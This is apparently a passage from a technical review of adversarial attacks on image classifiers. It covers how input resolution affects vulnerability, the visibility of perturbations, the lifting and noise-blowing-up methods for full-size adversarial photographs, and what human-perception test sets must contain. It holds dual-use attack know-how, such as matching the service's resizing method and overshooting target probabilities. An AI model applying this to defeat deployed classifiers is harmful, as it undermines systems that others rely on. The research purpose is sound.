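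Training on adversarial images made vulnerability depend less on image size. Strong enough training removed the dependence, but accuracy began to suffer at about that point. Enlarged pictures contain no new detail, and the network may have learned to undo the enlargement, so the team repeated the test with about 80,000 real ImageNet photographs at 256×256 and with shrunken copies of them. Vulnerability depended on size in much the same way. But training on adversarial images balanced accuracy and resistance better at full size than on the shrunken copies, so the extra pixels also helped the defender.

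### A guarantee for every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, take a different approach and ask what would be true of any classifier, however it was built. They treat each possible picture as a point in a cube with n dimensions, one for each value, running from 0 to 1. Their result, in the form used by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, who also correct a misprint in the exponent, is

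P ≥ 1 − U · exp(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ)).

P is the probability that a random picture from a given class is either already mislabelled or has an adversarial image close to it. "Close" means that the mean squared change per value is at most γ, so nγ is the square of the largest allowed L2 distance. U measures how concentrated the class is, by comparing its density at its densest point with that of a class spread evenly over all possible pictures. Its minimum is 1, for an even spread. The result also requires that the classifier give the class's label to no more than half of the cube.

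The proof uses the fact that, in a cube with many dimensions, almost every point lies a short distance from any region that fills at least half of the cube. If the label "frog" covers less than half, the other labels together fill at least half, so nearly every point labelled "frog" is close to a point with another label. Without U, the fraction on the right of the formula is the largest share of the cube that can be farther than the allowed distance from the other labels. Multiplying it by U gives the largest share of the class's pictures that could be safe.

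With U = 1 and an L2 distance of 1, the formula guarantees that at least 99.3% of pictures are mislabelled or can be fooled. For a 32×32 input, which has 3,072 values, that distance is a root-mean-square change of about 4.6 of the 255 steps. A 224×224 input has 150,528 values, so the same distance is a root-mean-square change one seventh as large, or about 0.66 of a step. An attacker could produce it by changing about 43% of the values by one step each.

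The guarantee applies to the total L2 distance and is of little use when the limit is on each value. At a limit of 8/255, the corresponding formula gives a probability below zero, even with U = 1.

### Why photographs escape the guarantee

The one-seventh figure depends on U staying the same as the picture grows. A class with U = 1 would consist of random static, but neighbouring pixels in real pictures tend to have similar values, so each class occupies a tiny part of the cube. This concentration gets stronger with more pixels, and U rises.

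Shafahi and colleagues show that this can cancel the advantage completely, using MNIST, a collection of 28×28 grey images of handwritten digits. They replace each pixel with a b×b block of identical pixels. If every classifier for the small digits has adversarial images within some L2 distance, every classifier for the enlarged digits has them within b times that distance, and the reverse also holds. Since the enlarged digit has b² times as many pixels, the change per pixel is the same at every size.

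Ordinary networks were nonetheless much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. When networks were trained on adversarial images, the distance needed to fool them roughly doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts. The researchers attribute the ordinary networks' weakness to their training, because enlarging the digits had not made the task harder to defend.

Half of their proof also works for photographs. Suppose a classifier takes a 224×224 input, averages each 7×7 block into one value and passes the result to a 32×32 network. Averaging can't increase the typical change per value, so an attacker must change the large picture by at least as much per value as it takes to fool the 32×32 network. A larger input therefore doesn't have to make a classifier easier to fool, although this one loses any accuracy it would have gained from the fine detail.

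Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how concentrated real classes are by fitting a box around the pictures of each class, aligned with the directions in which the pictures vary. They wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn). For a collection of vegetable-seed photographs, λ averaged 0.80 at 32×32 and 2.91 at 96×96, which means average box sides of 0.45 and 0.05 in a cube with sides of 1. A class that fits in such a box must have a U of at least e^(λn), so the guarantee can be useful only if πγ exceeds λ. Even at 32×32, this requires a typical change of about 129 steps out of 255, which would ruin the picture.

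The rise in λ may be partly an artefact. Each box at 96×96 has 27,648 dimensions, and the team filled it with about 30,000 rotated, cropped or otherwise altered versions of 300 seed photographs. With so few pictures per dimension, the thinnest sides of the box look thinner than they are. But at the changes that fool networks, with a γ of 0.0001 or less, λ would have to be more than two thousand times too large at 32×32 for the guarantee to be of any use. The guarantee therefore gives no reason to expect larger photographs to be easier to attack, and only experiments can show whether they are.

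### The same photographs at four sizes

A comparison of CIFAR-10 with ImageNet changes the subject matter and the number of classes along with the size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided this by shrinking the same high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They used three collections:

- 4,500 photographs of seeds from 15 vegetables
- 15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of food
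- 17,411 pictures made by ten image generators, where the task is to name the generator

For each collection and size, they trained four kinds of network in four versions each, 192 networks in all. One version was trained normally, and another was also trained on adversarial images. The other two cleaned each picture before classifying it, one with JPEG compression and the other with a noise-removing program. Each network took pictures of only one size.

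The attack had full access to the network and followed the gradient in small steps until the label changed, so it recorded roughly the smallest change that worked on each picture. The researchers then found the mean squared error within which the attack fooled the network on 90% of the pictures the network had originally labelled correctly. On the seeds, this error was 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ at 64×64 and 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ at 400×400 for the hardest network to fool at each size. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the square root of the error multiplied by 255 gives the typical change on the 0–255 scale. The table shows this change for the hardest network to fool at each size.

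| Collection | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Generated pictures | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The required change shrinks with each increase in input size. From 64×64 to 400×400, the number of values rises 39-fold, so by the square-root rule the typical change should be 6.25 times smaller. The observed change was only 3.9 times smaller for seeds, 2.4 times for food and 4.8 times for generated pictures.

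The drop for seeds comes partly from a change in which network was hardest to fool. At 64×64 it was EfficientNet trained on adversarial images, and at the other sizes it was ResNet-50 trained the same way. ResNet-50 alone fell from about 4.0 steps to 1.7, and EfficientNet from 6.6 to 1.2. The food figures are easier to interpret because ResNet-50 trained on adversarial images was the hardest to fool at all four sizes.

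These figures come from defended networks. With ordinary training, ResNet-50 needed a typical change of only 0.94 steps at 64×64 on the food pictures, and 0.33 at 400×400. Changing one value in nine by a single step could produce the 0.33 figure. A change of 0.94 steps may be invisible if it is spread evenly, so a larger input matters most for visibility when the classifier is hard to fool. Like L2, the typical change doesn't show how evenly an attack spreads its changes.

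### Does choosing the wrong label cost less in a larger picture?

A targeted attack must reach one particular label's region of the cube, which may fill much less than half of it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the argument about cubes to this case. If every label covers at least a share V of all possible pictures, an extra L2 distance of about √(ln(1/V)/π), which doesn't depend on n, is enough to reach any chosen label. For V = 1/1,000, this distance is about 1.5, a typical change of 6.8 steps in a 32×32 picture and about one step in a 224×224 picture.

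This result has the same weakness as the untargeted one, because it needs a U that doesn't grow with n. It also assumes that V doesn't shrink as the picture grows. The researchers consider this reasonable because the labels share the whole cube between them. But nearly every point in the cube is an image of static, and a network could classify photographs accurately while giving almost all static the same label. The other labels would then cover very little of the cube.

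In the experiments, the attacker paid extra for the choice of label at every size:

| Collection | Untargeted, 64×64 | Targeted, 64×64 | Untargeted, 400×400 | Targeted, 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 12.9 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Food | 4.5 | 8.5 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Generated pictures | 2.2 | 4.0 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

The numbers are typical changes in steps, with the targeted ones averaged over all the target labels. The extra change needed for a targeted attack shrank in absolute terms as the pictures grew. The ratio of targeted to untargeted mean squared error fell from 3.8 to about 2.3 for seeds and from 3.6 to 2.6 for food. For generated pictures, it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 at 128×128 and then rose to 3.9 at 400×400. The researchers attribute the rise to the tiny errors involved, which make ratios unstable. For the hardest target label at 400×400, the ratio was still between 3.2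 and 6.5. The theory predicts that the ratio approaches 1 in very large pictures, but none of these ratios is close to 1.

### What might cause the trend

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether larger inputs need smaller changes because of their geometry, the way real pictures are distributed, or the networks themselves. Judging by their figures, size alone does not seem to force the fall. At 64×64, the best seed network needed a typical change of 6.6 steps. Averaging 400×400 pictures down to 64×64 before passing them to that network should give a classifier that needs about as large a change, while the best network trained directly on 400×400 pictures needed only 1.7. The averaging classifier would probably be less accurate, since the networks for smaller pictures generally were.

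*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) offers an explanation that involves both the pictures and the networks. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, but the paper reports estimates that the pictures vary in only 9 to 32 independent ways. Training teaches a network how to respond to those variations but gives little guidance about other changes, because the training pictures don't vary in those ways. An attack can make one of these other changes, and the network's answer may change although a person sees the same object.

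They prove for a simple two-layer network that the change needed per value shrinks towards zero as the number of untrained directions grows. The required L2 distance levels off, so the gain comes from spreading a fixed total over more values. To test this, they added a plain grey border to digit images, enlarging them from 784 pixels to 1,156 or more without adding information. The network became easier to fool, but this doesn't show that the attack became harder to see, because noise is especially easy to see on a plain border.

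They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. The estimated number of independent ways in which the pictures vary barely changed, while the number of pixel values rose 25-fold. All the networks were about 99% accurate, but those with larger inputs were easier to fool. The idea may also explain why training on adversarial images helps, since those images vary in the directions that ordinary training leaves out.

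The number of values the attacker controls seems to matter even if the network's input size stays the same. One of the 2026 networks, built on CLIP, resizes every picture to 224×224. On the food photographs, the mean squared error needed to fool its undefended version halved when the pictures went from 64×64 to 128×128 before resizing. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) reports a similar result for programs that flag pictures unlike their training data. CIFAR pictures were harder to attack when the attacker had to alter the 32×32 original than when they could alter the enlarged 384×384 version.

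### Where a larger input doesn't help the attacker

The trend doesn't hold at every size. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, resized handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 pictures to a range of sizes, trained networks on each, and measured the share of correctly labelled pictures that kept their label under attack. This share generally fell as the pictures grew, but it was also low when they were very small. The researchers suspect that networks trained on tiny pictures overfit (fit their training pictures too closely), because accuracy on unaltered test pictures fell too.

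The weakness at very small sizes didn't appear with the Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack. CW searches for the smallest L2 change that works, while the other attacks in the study push towards a fixed limit on each value, so the weakness may depend on the kind of attack. An attack on 32×32 pictures could benefit from the network's poor training at that size, and its success would then be a poor guide to larger inputs.

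*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) compared ImageNet pictures at 56, 112 and 224 pixels per side and concluded that larger ones may be easier to attack. But *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) found that networks trained on adversarial images labelled more pictures correctly under attack as the test pictures got larger, up to a peak at 256×256, with the same limit on how much each pixel value could change.

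The 2023 study resized the test pictures without retraining the networks, whereas the 2026 study trained a new network for every size, so they measured different effects of size. The share of pictures labelled correctly under attack also depends on both how many the network gets right to begin with and how many of those it still gets right after the attack. In the 2023 study, accuracy on unaltered pictures rose with size, which could outweigh some loss of resistance. In the 2026 experiments, networks with larger inputs could likewise score better overall under very small changes because they started with fewer mistakes.

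### How large each pixel looks on a screen

The size of a picture also affects how visible a given change is, regardless of the classifier. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues assume that the same change per value is about equally visible at every input size. This is roughly right if the viewer sees each picture with one screen pixel per picture pixel. From 61 cm away, a 32×32 picture then covers about 0.8 degrees of the visual field and a 224×224 picture about 5.6 degrees, but the pixels in both appear the same size.

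People usually enlarge a 32×32 picture, because at one screen pixel per image pixel it would be less than a centimetre wide on an ordinary monitor. Suppose that a 32×32 picture and a 224×224 picture both fill 8 degrees of the viewer's visual field. The small one has four pixels per degree, so noise that alternates from pixel to pixel repeats twice per degree, within the range where people are most sensitive. The large one has 28 pixels per degree, so the same noise repeats 14 times per degree, where people need much more contrast to see it. Changing every value by two steps would therefore be easier to see in the small picture.

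A larger input may therefore let a smaller change fool the classifier, and it may also make the grain look finer. A study that enlarges CIFAR-10 pictures for its viewers and shows ImageNet pictures at native size mixes these two effects. Showing both sets of pictures at the same physical size would still mix them, but it would match how people usually see such pictures. Measuring the first effect alone requires comparing the changes themselves, as in the 2026 experiments.

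### What a search has to find

All the gains described so far went to attackers who could follow the gradient. A black-box search has to find a good pattern by trial and error, and a larger image gives it more to search. According to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the Euclidean length of the gradient of a network's output doesn't depend on the input size, at least before training. Random noise of a fixed strength per value therefore has about the same effect on a large input as on a small one, while the best pattern of the same strength has seven times the effect at 224×224 that it has at 32×32. So an attack benefits from a larger input only if it finds something close to the best pattern.

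Finding the smaller change takes more queries on a larger input. An attacker who estimates the gradient by nudging one value at a time needs 3,072 queries per estimate at 32×32 and 150,528 at 224×224. An evolutionary algorithm doesn't measure every value, but by the same rule, moving one value by one step has only one seventh of the effect at 224×224 that it has at 32×32. If the search builds its change from such steps, it needs about seven times as many useful ones. This may partly explain why Chitic's attack on ten ImageNet classifiers took 2,712 generations on average, although its settings also differed from those of the CIFAR-10 attacks.

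A mutation operator can reduce the search by changing pixels in blocks. With 7×7 blocks, a 224×224 picture has only 1,024 blocks, as many as a 32×32 picture has pixels. But the attacker can then no longer change each value independently, which made the larger picture easier to attack. The noise would also look coarser, because each block would be as large as a pixel of a 32×32 picture shown at the same size.

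## Photographs larger than the classifier's input

A 2448×3264 photograph has about eight million pixels, but a classifier with a 224×224 input receives a copy with only 50,176. Software makes the copy by merging about 159 neighbouring pixels into each new one. Most attacks alter only this copy, which is enough if the attacker can give it directly to the classifier. But nobody who sees the full-size photograph would mistake the copy for it, because the copy has fewer than 1% of the pixels.

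To replace the original, an attacker needs an adversarial image of the same size that still gets the wrong label after software shrinks it. Leprévost, Topal and Mancellari (2025), in *Réseaux neuronaux convolutionnels et reconnaissance d'images*, note that people who post photographs on social networks may want such images to stop classifiers from tracking them, and those photographs are usually large. Their group at the University of Luxembourg, where Chitic wrote the thesis on the evolutionary attack, has published two methods for making full-size adversarial images.

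### Speed, survival and visual quality

The group names three difficulties. The search is slower because a larger photograph has far more values to explore. The image must also stay adversarial after software shrinks it, and shrinking can weaken or erase the changes. Finally, people must not notice the changes at the photograph's native size, not only in a small copy.

Chitic ran the evolutionary algorithm directly on large photographs to test how slow it would be. For each of ten ImageNet classifiers, Chitic used the photograph and target label that had been quickest with the group's indirect method, described below. The photographs measured 910×607 or 1280×800, which is 11 or 20 times as many pixels as the classifier's input. After 48 hours, all ten classifiers still gave the original label, and the highest probability for a target label was 0.0007. Each generation took about 5.7 seconds,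 compared with 0.6 at 224×224. Chitic estimates that such an attack could take weeks or months, and that some might never succeed.

Shrinking the photograph probably adds to the delay. If software averages 20 pixels into one, raising a single value by 1 raises the corresponding input value by only 0.05, and opposite changes to neighbouring pixels cancel out. Each mutation therefore changes the classifier's probabilities much less than it would at 224×224, which leaves the search with smaller differences to select on.

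### Lifting

The group's first method, lifting, does the search at the small size. Call the original photograph A, the function that shrinks it to the input size ρ, the function that enlarges a picture to the size of A λ, and the classifier C. The method has four steps:

1. Shrink the photograph: a = ρ(A).
2. Attack the small copy a with any method that works at that size, which gives a small adversarial image d.
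3. Enlarge the whole of it: D = λ(d).
4. Shrink the result and check that C(ρ(D)) is still the target label.

The last step is necessary because shrinking does not exactly undo enlarging, so ρ(λ(d)) usually differs from d.

Leprévost, Topal and colleagues (2022) tested lifting on ten classifiers in *A strategy creating high-resolution adversarial images against convolutional neural networks* and succeeded in 900 of 1,000 trials. Chitic, a co-author, gives the details in the thesis. The team used ten photographs, two of them pictures by the artist Speedy Graphito, and chose a random target label for each. The algorithm could change each value in the small copy by at most 16 and had 35,000 generations to give the target label a probability of 0.55, measured after the copy was enlarged and shrunk again. Successful runs took 81 minutes on average, ranging from 48 for MobileNet to 119 for NASNetMobile.

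The 1,000 trials test only 100 combinations of photograph and classifier, with ten runs of each. Some of the original photographs may also have been easy to attack, since VGG-16 gave the original label a probability below 0.5 for six of the ten, and only 0.08 for one it labelled "coffee mug".

Lifting blurs the photograph, because the enlarged image contains only the detail that fits into 224×224 pixels. The usual enlarging functions compute each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones, so, apart from rounding, enlarging a sum gives the sum of the enlarged parts. The difference between the lifted image and the original is therefore

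D − A = [λ(a) − A] + λ(d − a).

The bracketed term is the detail that the photograph loses when it is shrunk and enlarged without an attack. The other term is the enlarged perturbation. In the 2022 study, the bracketed term had an average L2 distance of about 36,600, or a change of very roughly 15 to 18 steps out of 255 in a typical value. The perturbation in the small copies was about 7 steps, so most of the damage came from resizing.

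The attacked photographs were on average slightly closer to their originals than the photographs that were only resized, whose average distance was 32,699. Chitic suspects a statistical artefact. The likely cause is that the average for the attacked photographs leaves out failed runs, so the two averages cover different mixtures of photographs.

Chitic judged visual quality by looking at examples from some distance and zooming in on parts of them, without independent viewers. From a distance the examples looked good. Close up, the fine detail was blurry, equally so in the attacked photographs and in copies that had only been resized. Chitic counts this in the attack's favour because a viewer can't tell the attack from ordinary resizing. That argument works only if the viewer never sees the original, since anyone who puts the two photographs side by side and zooms in can pick out the blurry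 one.

### How resizing weakens the perturbation

The check in the last step can fail even if the small image fools the classifier. Suppose software doubles the height and width of a perturbation by linear interpolation, so that along each direction a new pixel takes three quarters of its value from the nearest old pixel and one quarter from the next nearest. The software then rounds the values to whole numbers and later shrinks the result by averaging each 2×2 block.

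| Perturbation in the small image | After enlarging | After rounding | After shrinking again |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 everywhere | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Stripes one pixel wide, +4 and −4 | ±2 | ±2 | ±2 |
| Checkerboard of +4 and −4 | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| Checkerboard of +1 and −1 | ±0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Interpolation leaves an even change intact, but it halves the strength of stripes and cuts a checkerboard's by three quarters, because it mixes each pixel with neighbours that changed the opposite way. These figures ignore the pixels at the picture's edges. Rounding then removes the faint checkerboard, leaving the attacker with the original photograph. Larger changes survive rounding, but it can remove the single steps that an evolutionary algorithm tends to make. Pixel values near the ends of the range cause a further loss, since a pixel at 250 can rise by only 5.

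Chitic compared four resizing methods that software uses: nearest neighbour, which copies the closest pixel, and bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos interpolation, which average over progressively larger neighbourhoods. The team shrank and enlarged unaltered photographs with all 16 pairings of these methods and measured how far the probability of the original label fell. Bicubic shrinking with Lanczos enlarging gave the smallest drop, 0.039. Using Lanczos for both gave a drop of about 0.06 but kept the result closest to the original photograph in L2 distance, so the team chose that pair.

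Adversarial images lost more when enlarged and shrunk back, which moved the small image by more than half the L2 distance that the attack had moved it. The loss in the target label's probability grew during the search. Its maximum averaged about 0.04 for VGG-16 and VGG-19, but between 0.20 and 0.36 for the other eight classifiers. An attacker who wants a probability of 0.55 from DenseNet-169, which had the largest loss, should therefore aim for about 0.91 on the small image.

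These figures assume that the attacker shrinks the picture in the same way as the classifier's software. In its appendix, *The Noise Blowing-Up Strategy Creates High Quality High Resolution Adversarial Images* (2024) tests every combination of Lanczos and nearest neighbour for the three resizings: shrinking before the attack, enlarging, and shrinking afterwards. The small images started with a target probability of about 0.55. When the two shrinking steps used the same method, the average drop in that probability was between 0.04 and 0.35, and it was smallest with Lanczos throughout. When the two steps used different methods, the average drop was between 0.48 and 0.53, nearly all the probability the attack had gained.

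In a real black-box attack, the attacker may not know which resizing method the service uses. A mismatch is a realistic risk because the group tested with Lanczos, while the default in Keras, the software library they used, is nearest neighbour. The attacker could try each common method and submit the results, which would take a few extra queries. The published success rates don't account for this problem.

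### Noise blowing-up

The second method enlarges only the perturbation and adds it to the untouched photograph:

D = A + λ(d − a).

The rest of the procedure stays the same, including the check that C(ρ(D)) is the target label. The blur term disappears from D − A, which leaves only the enlarged perturbation. The classifier also receives a cleaner picture. If shrinking averages pixels too, then

ρ(D) = a + ρ(λ(d − a)),

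apart from rounding and clipping. Resizing still weakens the perturbation but no longer alters the picture underneath. With lifting, the classifier receives ρ(λ(a)) + ρ(λ(d − a)), in which the picture has changed as well.

Leprévost, Topal and Mancellari (2023), in *Creating High-Resolution Adversarial Images Against Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced the method because lifting had only partly solved the problem of visual quality. They reused the ten photographs and target labels of the 2022 study and ran the evolutionary attack ten times on each photograph, against VGG-16 alone. The enlarged images fooled the classifier, but this was an easy test because resizing had lowered VGG-16's probabilities very little in the earlier study. The new method also needs less computation, because the program can enlarge and shrink the image just once, after the search, if the approximate loss of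 probability is known in advance.

The team illustrated the gain in visual quality with one photograph, showing the original, the lifted version and the new version. They call the new images "almost indistinguishable" from the originals. The new images very plausibly look better than the lifted ones, since the formula shows that the blur is gone, but the comparison doesn't establish that people would fail to notice the remaining differences from the originals.

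Topal, Mancellari and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2024, with 100 photographs, ten classifiers and seven attacks. The average success rate was 75% for targeted attacks and 64% for untargeted ones, although untargeted attacks are usually easier. The likely reason is that an untargeted attack can stop as soon as the label changes, so weakening the perturbation slightly brings the original label back. A targeted attack that has to reach a probability of 0.55 can weaken a little without losing its label.

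The team then retried the failed cases with a slightly modified method, and the success rates rose above 98.9%. Adjusting the method can therefore fix most failures after enlarging. The simplest adjustment is the one the team had recommended for lifting, a higher target probability on the small image. This would usually take a larger perturbation, so even with a success rate near 100%, some photographs may look less clean than those that succeeded at the first attempt.

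Most of the photographs were also not very large. Two measure 2448×3264, but only nine of the 100 have a side longer than 1,200 pixels, and many are close to 375×500. Shrinking a 375×500 photograph to 224×224 merges fewer than four pixels, on average, into each new one, compared with 159 for the two largest. The overall averages therefore mainly reflect small enlargements.

### Attacking only the pixels that matter

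In both methods, the attack on the small copy takes most of the time. *Zone-of-Interest Strategy for the Creation of High-Resolution Adversarial Images* (Leprévost, Topal and Mancellari, 2023) proposes restricting the attack to selected zones of the picture, which should make any attack faster because the search space is smaller. Noise blowing-up can then bring the result to full size. The paper leaves experimental validation to future work.

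Mancellari, Topal and Leprévost (2025) carried out such a test in *PoI+NBU* with individual pixels, which they call pixels of interest. They find these pixels with BagNet, a separate network that classifies a picture from small patches, so its output can show which pixels support a given label. The program ranks the pixels by how much they support the original label and again by how much they support the target label. It then merges the top share of each ranking and lets the evolutionary algorithm change only those pixels. The attacker needs no inside knowledge of the target classifier, because BagNet is used in its place to choose the pixels.

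They tested the idea on 100 ImageNet photographs against MobileNet, with at most 10,000 generations and a required target probability of 0.55. They made 1,800 attempts at 224×224, using three values of ε (8, 12 and 16) and changing either all the pixels or only a top share of them, with five shares from 10% to 35%. The algorithm rarely succeeded with shares below 10%. The best setting was the top 35% with ε at 16, which they report was 67.2% faster than the attack on all pixels.

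The speed figure comes from only two photographs, an acorn and a maraca, because the attack succeeded with every setting only on those. Evolutionary runs vary a lot by chance, so two photographs can't give a reliable average. The restriction was also mild, since merging the top 35% for the two labels covered 70.4% of the picture on average and left only about three pixels in ten untouched.

With the best setting, the attack succeeded on 56 of the 100 small copies. MobileNet had been much easier to fool in Chitic's earlier tests, where 99 of 100 attacks reached a stricter target probability of 0.75 within the same number of generations. The settings differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that the restriction caused the failures, but it suggests that a faster search may succeed less often.

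The classifier still gave 44 of the 56 images the target label after enlargement. Their average probability for that label was 0.301, a drop of 0.251 and well below the 0.55 required of the small image. Finding the pixels took about four seconds and enlarging the noise less than one, while the attack itself took 23 and 84 minutes on the two photographs the team timed. Mancellari and colleagues say their method suits any attack, but they tested it only with the evolutionary algorithm because they lacked full access to the code of the others.

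They also tried grouping the chosen pixels into rectangular zones, which should have spread the changes more evenly, but observers could see the rectangles. A selection that covered 4.7% of the picture as single pixels covered 65% after grouping, and the attack became slower and less successful. Restricting an attack to an area can therefore make it easier to see, because the border between altered and unaltered pixels may show.

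### Looking at the result at full size

None of these studies reports a test in which independent viewers compared the full-size images. The 2024 study uses formulas, including FID, to assess human perception. Mancellari and colleagues show three pairs of photographs and state that people cannot tell the original from the altered version. They also cite an average FID of 54.5 between the two sets, but 44 photographs are far too few for a reliable score.

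Perturbations are probably hardest to hide in the largest photographs. Noise blowing-up turns each pixel of the small perturbation into a patch. In Leprévost and colleagues' worked example, a 960×1280 photograph, a patch is about 4×6 pixels, and at 2448×3264 it is about 11×15. At that larger size, the finest pattern the small image can hold, alternating from pixel to pixel, repeats every 22 to 29 pixels. On a screen with 60 pixels per degree of visual angle, this is two to three cycles per degree, near the peak of human contrast sensitivity.

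A viewer who opens such a photograph at native size sees only part of it at once, but sees the noise at close to the scale where it is easiest to notice. A perturbation as strong as the one in the lifting study, with a typical change of about 7 steps, would probably show as faint blotches on a clear sky. Interpolation weakens the finest patterns, which makes them harder to see but also less effective against the classifier.

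For a 375×500 photograph, the same alternating pattern repeats 13 to 18 times per degree, and people need much more contrast to notice it at that frequency. Photographs of that size make up most of the 2024 test, so they are a poor guide to how an altered eight-megapixel photograph would look. A viewing test would have to use large originals, show them at native size, and let people scroll to the smooth areas.

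## What a test dataset has to contain

A finding that people cannot see an attack's changes applies only to images like those tested. The evolutionary attack started from ten CIFAR-10 images, one per class, which limits what its results can show.

### What ten small pictures leave open

CIFAR-10's classes are so coarse that the same-label claim is easy to meet, since viewers can tell a frog from a truck even through heavy noise. The small images also make the no-suspicion test easier to pass. A 32×32 photograph looks blocky or blurred when enlarged enough to see, so viewers may attribute grain to low image quality when the same grain would bother them in a sharp photograph.

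With only one original per class, a test can't separate the effect of the class from the effect of the picture. Chitic notes that the number of generations varied a lot between pictures of the same class, but still concludes that turning one animal into another, or one object into another, took fewer generations than turning an animal into an object or the reverse. This held with L2 as the similarity measure, where runs averaged about 39 generations within a group and 45 between groups. With SSIM, the averages were 44 within a group and 41 between groups. A later chapter of the thesis, on image filters, uses 50 originals per class.

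### A hundred photographs and ten classifiers

Chitic's thesis and *One evolutionary algorithm deceives humans and ten convolutional neural networks* (Topal, Chitic and Leprévost, 2023) describe the move to ImageNet. Chitic drew ten pairs of classes at random, each with an original class and a target class, such as llama and agama (a lizard) or broom and dingo. Ten photographs from each original class gave 100 originals. The attack ran once on each photograph against each of ten classifiers, with a target probability of 0.75 and a limit of 10,000 generations.

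Chitic also cut the population from 160 candidates to 40. In a trial on five photographs, the larger population needed about a quarter fewer generations but took nearly four times as long.

| Goal | Success rate | Generations | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 97.0% | 2,183 | 13 |
| Target label has the highest probability | 96.8% | 2,712 | 16 |
| Target label reaches 0.75 | 92.8% | 3,417 | 20 |

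The last two columns are averages over successful runs. All three rows come from the same runs, which had a target confidence of 0.75 and met the easier goals on the way. The 96.8% therefore includes images that never reached that target. At 0.75, the success rate ranged from 80% for NASNetMobile to 99% for VGG-16 and MobileNet. Successful runs at that level took about 137,000 queries on average, which the operator of an online service might well notice.

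The experiment showed that the search still works with 49 times as many values to explore, 1,000 classes and several network designs. The 1,000 runs provide less evidence than 1,000 independent runs would, because they reuse 100 photographs and eight of the ten classifiers belong to three families (DenseNet, ResNet and VGG). A photograph that is easy to attack on one network is probably easy to attack on others in the same family.

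Chitic's work did not test whether people could see the changes. The article's abstract calls the images indistinguishable to the human eye, but in the thesis this claim rests on the authors' own inspection. The average L2 distance at a probability of 0.75 was 3,132. If this is the ordinary Euclidean length, a typical pixel value changed by about 8 steps out of 255. In two surveys where no value could change by more than 8 steps, viewers flagged 27% and over 80% of the altered pictures, so the changes in Chitic's images may often be visible.

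### Which photographs to use

Each original needs a label that nobody would dispute. Fazlija and colleagues found ImageNet photographs that show two of the dataset's classes at once, such as a starfish with a sea anemone. If an attack changes the classifier's label from one to the other, the classifier hasn't made a mistake. Similar dog breeds are a harder case. The photograph shows only one dog, but most people can't tell a Siberian husky from an Alaskan malamute, so they can neither confirm the original label nor call the new one wrong. Researchers can merge such classes or, like Chitic, pick target classes at random from all 1,000, which rarely pairs similar classes.

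Each image's label must also still be correct after the attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that attacks on CIFAR-10 can produce "invalid" images, which no longer match their original label. A classifier that gives such an image a different label may be right. The paper's human study had only three participants, so its estimate of how often this happens is rough.

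The classifier must label the original correctly before the attack, because otherwise a wrong label afterwards does not show that the attack worked. In Chitic's experiment, 34 of the 1,000 combinations of photograph and classifier failed this condition. Photographs that the classifier only just gets right can also distort the results. VGG-16 gave one photograph of red wine a probability of 0.59 for its class and one of an armadillo 1.00. The wine photograph probably needs a smaller change to be misclassified, so a dataset full of such photographs would make an attack look subtler than it is.

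A test set should include both smooth and textured scenes, with results reported separately for each. If viewers spot the noise in 90% of photographs with a large area of clear sky and in 10% of forest scenes, a test set with one sky photograph for every nine forest scenes gives an overall detection rate of 18%, while an even split gives 50% for the same attack. The human studies don't use a common set of scenes. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* used portraits and *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* used birds, so their detection rates could differ even for identical noise.

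Some originals should be large. A street photograph of several megapixels may contain a readable shop sign that becomes a smudge when the image is shrunk to 224×224, so a test on the small copy can't show whether the attack damages the lettering. Even the Luxembourg group's studies of full-size images mostly used fairly small photographs.

The number of photographs limits how strong a claim can be. If an attack leaves no visible mark on any of 100 randomly chosen photographs, the true share with visible marks could still be as high as 3%. With 3,000 photographs, the limit falls to 0.1%. The test also needs enough answers from viewers. Suppose researchers run a two-way forced-choice test and will ignore any score below 55% correct. If viewers are only guessing, the researchers need about 620 independent answers for an 80% chance of ruling out a score of 55% or more. They need more in practice,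 because answers from the same viewer or about the same photograph tend to be similar.

### How SCOOTER chose its photographs

Fazlija and colleagues started with ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Using corrected labels from earlier research, they removed every photograph that showed none of the 1,000 classes or more than one, which left 39,394. For each class with at least five photographs left, they took the five that their classifier labelled correctly with the highest confidence. Some classes had fewer than five correctly labelled photographs, so this gave 4,951 in total.

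The researchers inspected the results by hand, aiming for three clean photographs per class. They removed collages, computer-generated scenes, and pictures with watermarks, filters, coloured frames or other signs of editing, and cropped some pictures so they could keep them. They had to intervene in 553 of the 1,000 classes, and dropped the "website" class because its pictures are screenshots. The final set has 2,966 photographs, all at their original dimensions except the cropped ones.

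This work was necessary because a viewer who flags a watermarked original as modified is correct, but the study would count that answer as a false alarm. Many attack papers use a ready-made set from a 2017 competition, but Fazlija and colleagues rejected it, partly for this reason. Some of its pictures have watermarks or artificial backgrounds, and sets of that kind also tend to use one size for all pictures.

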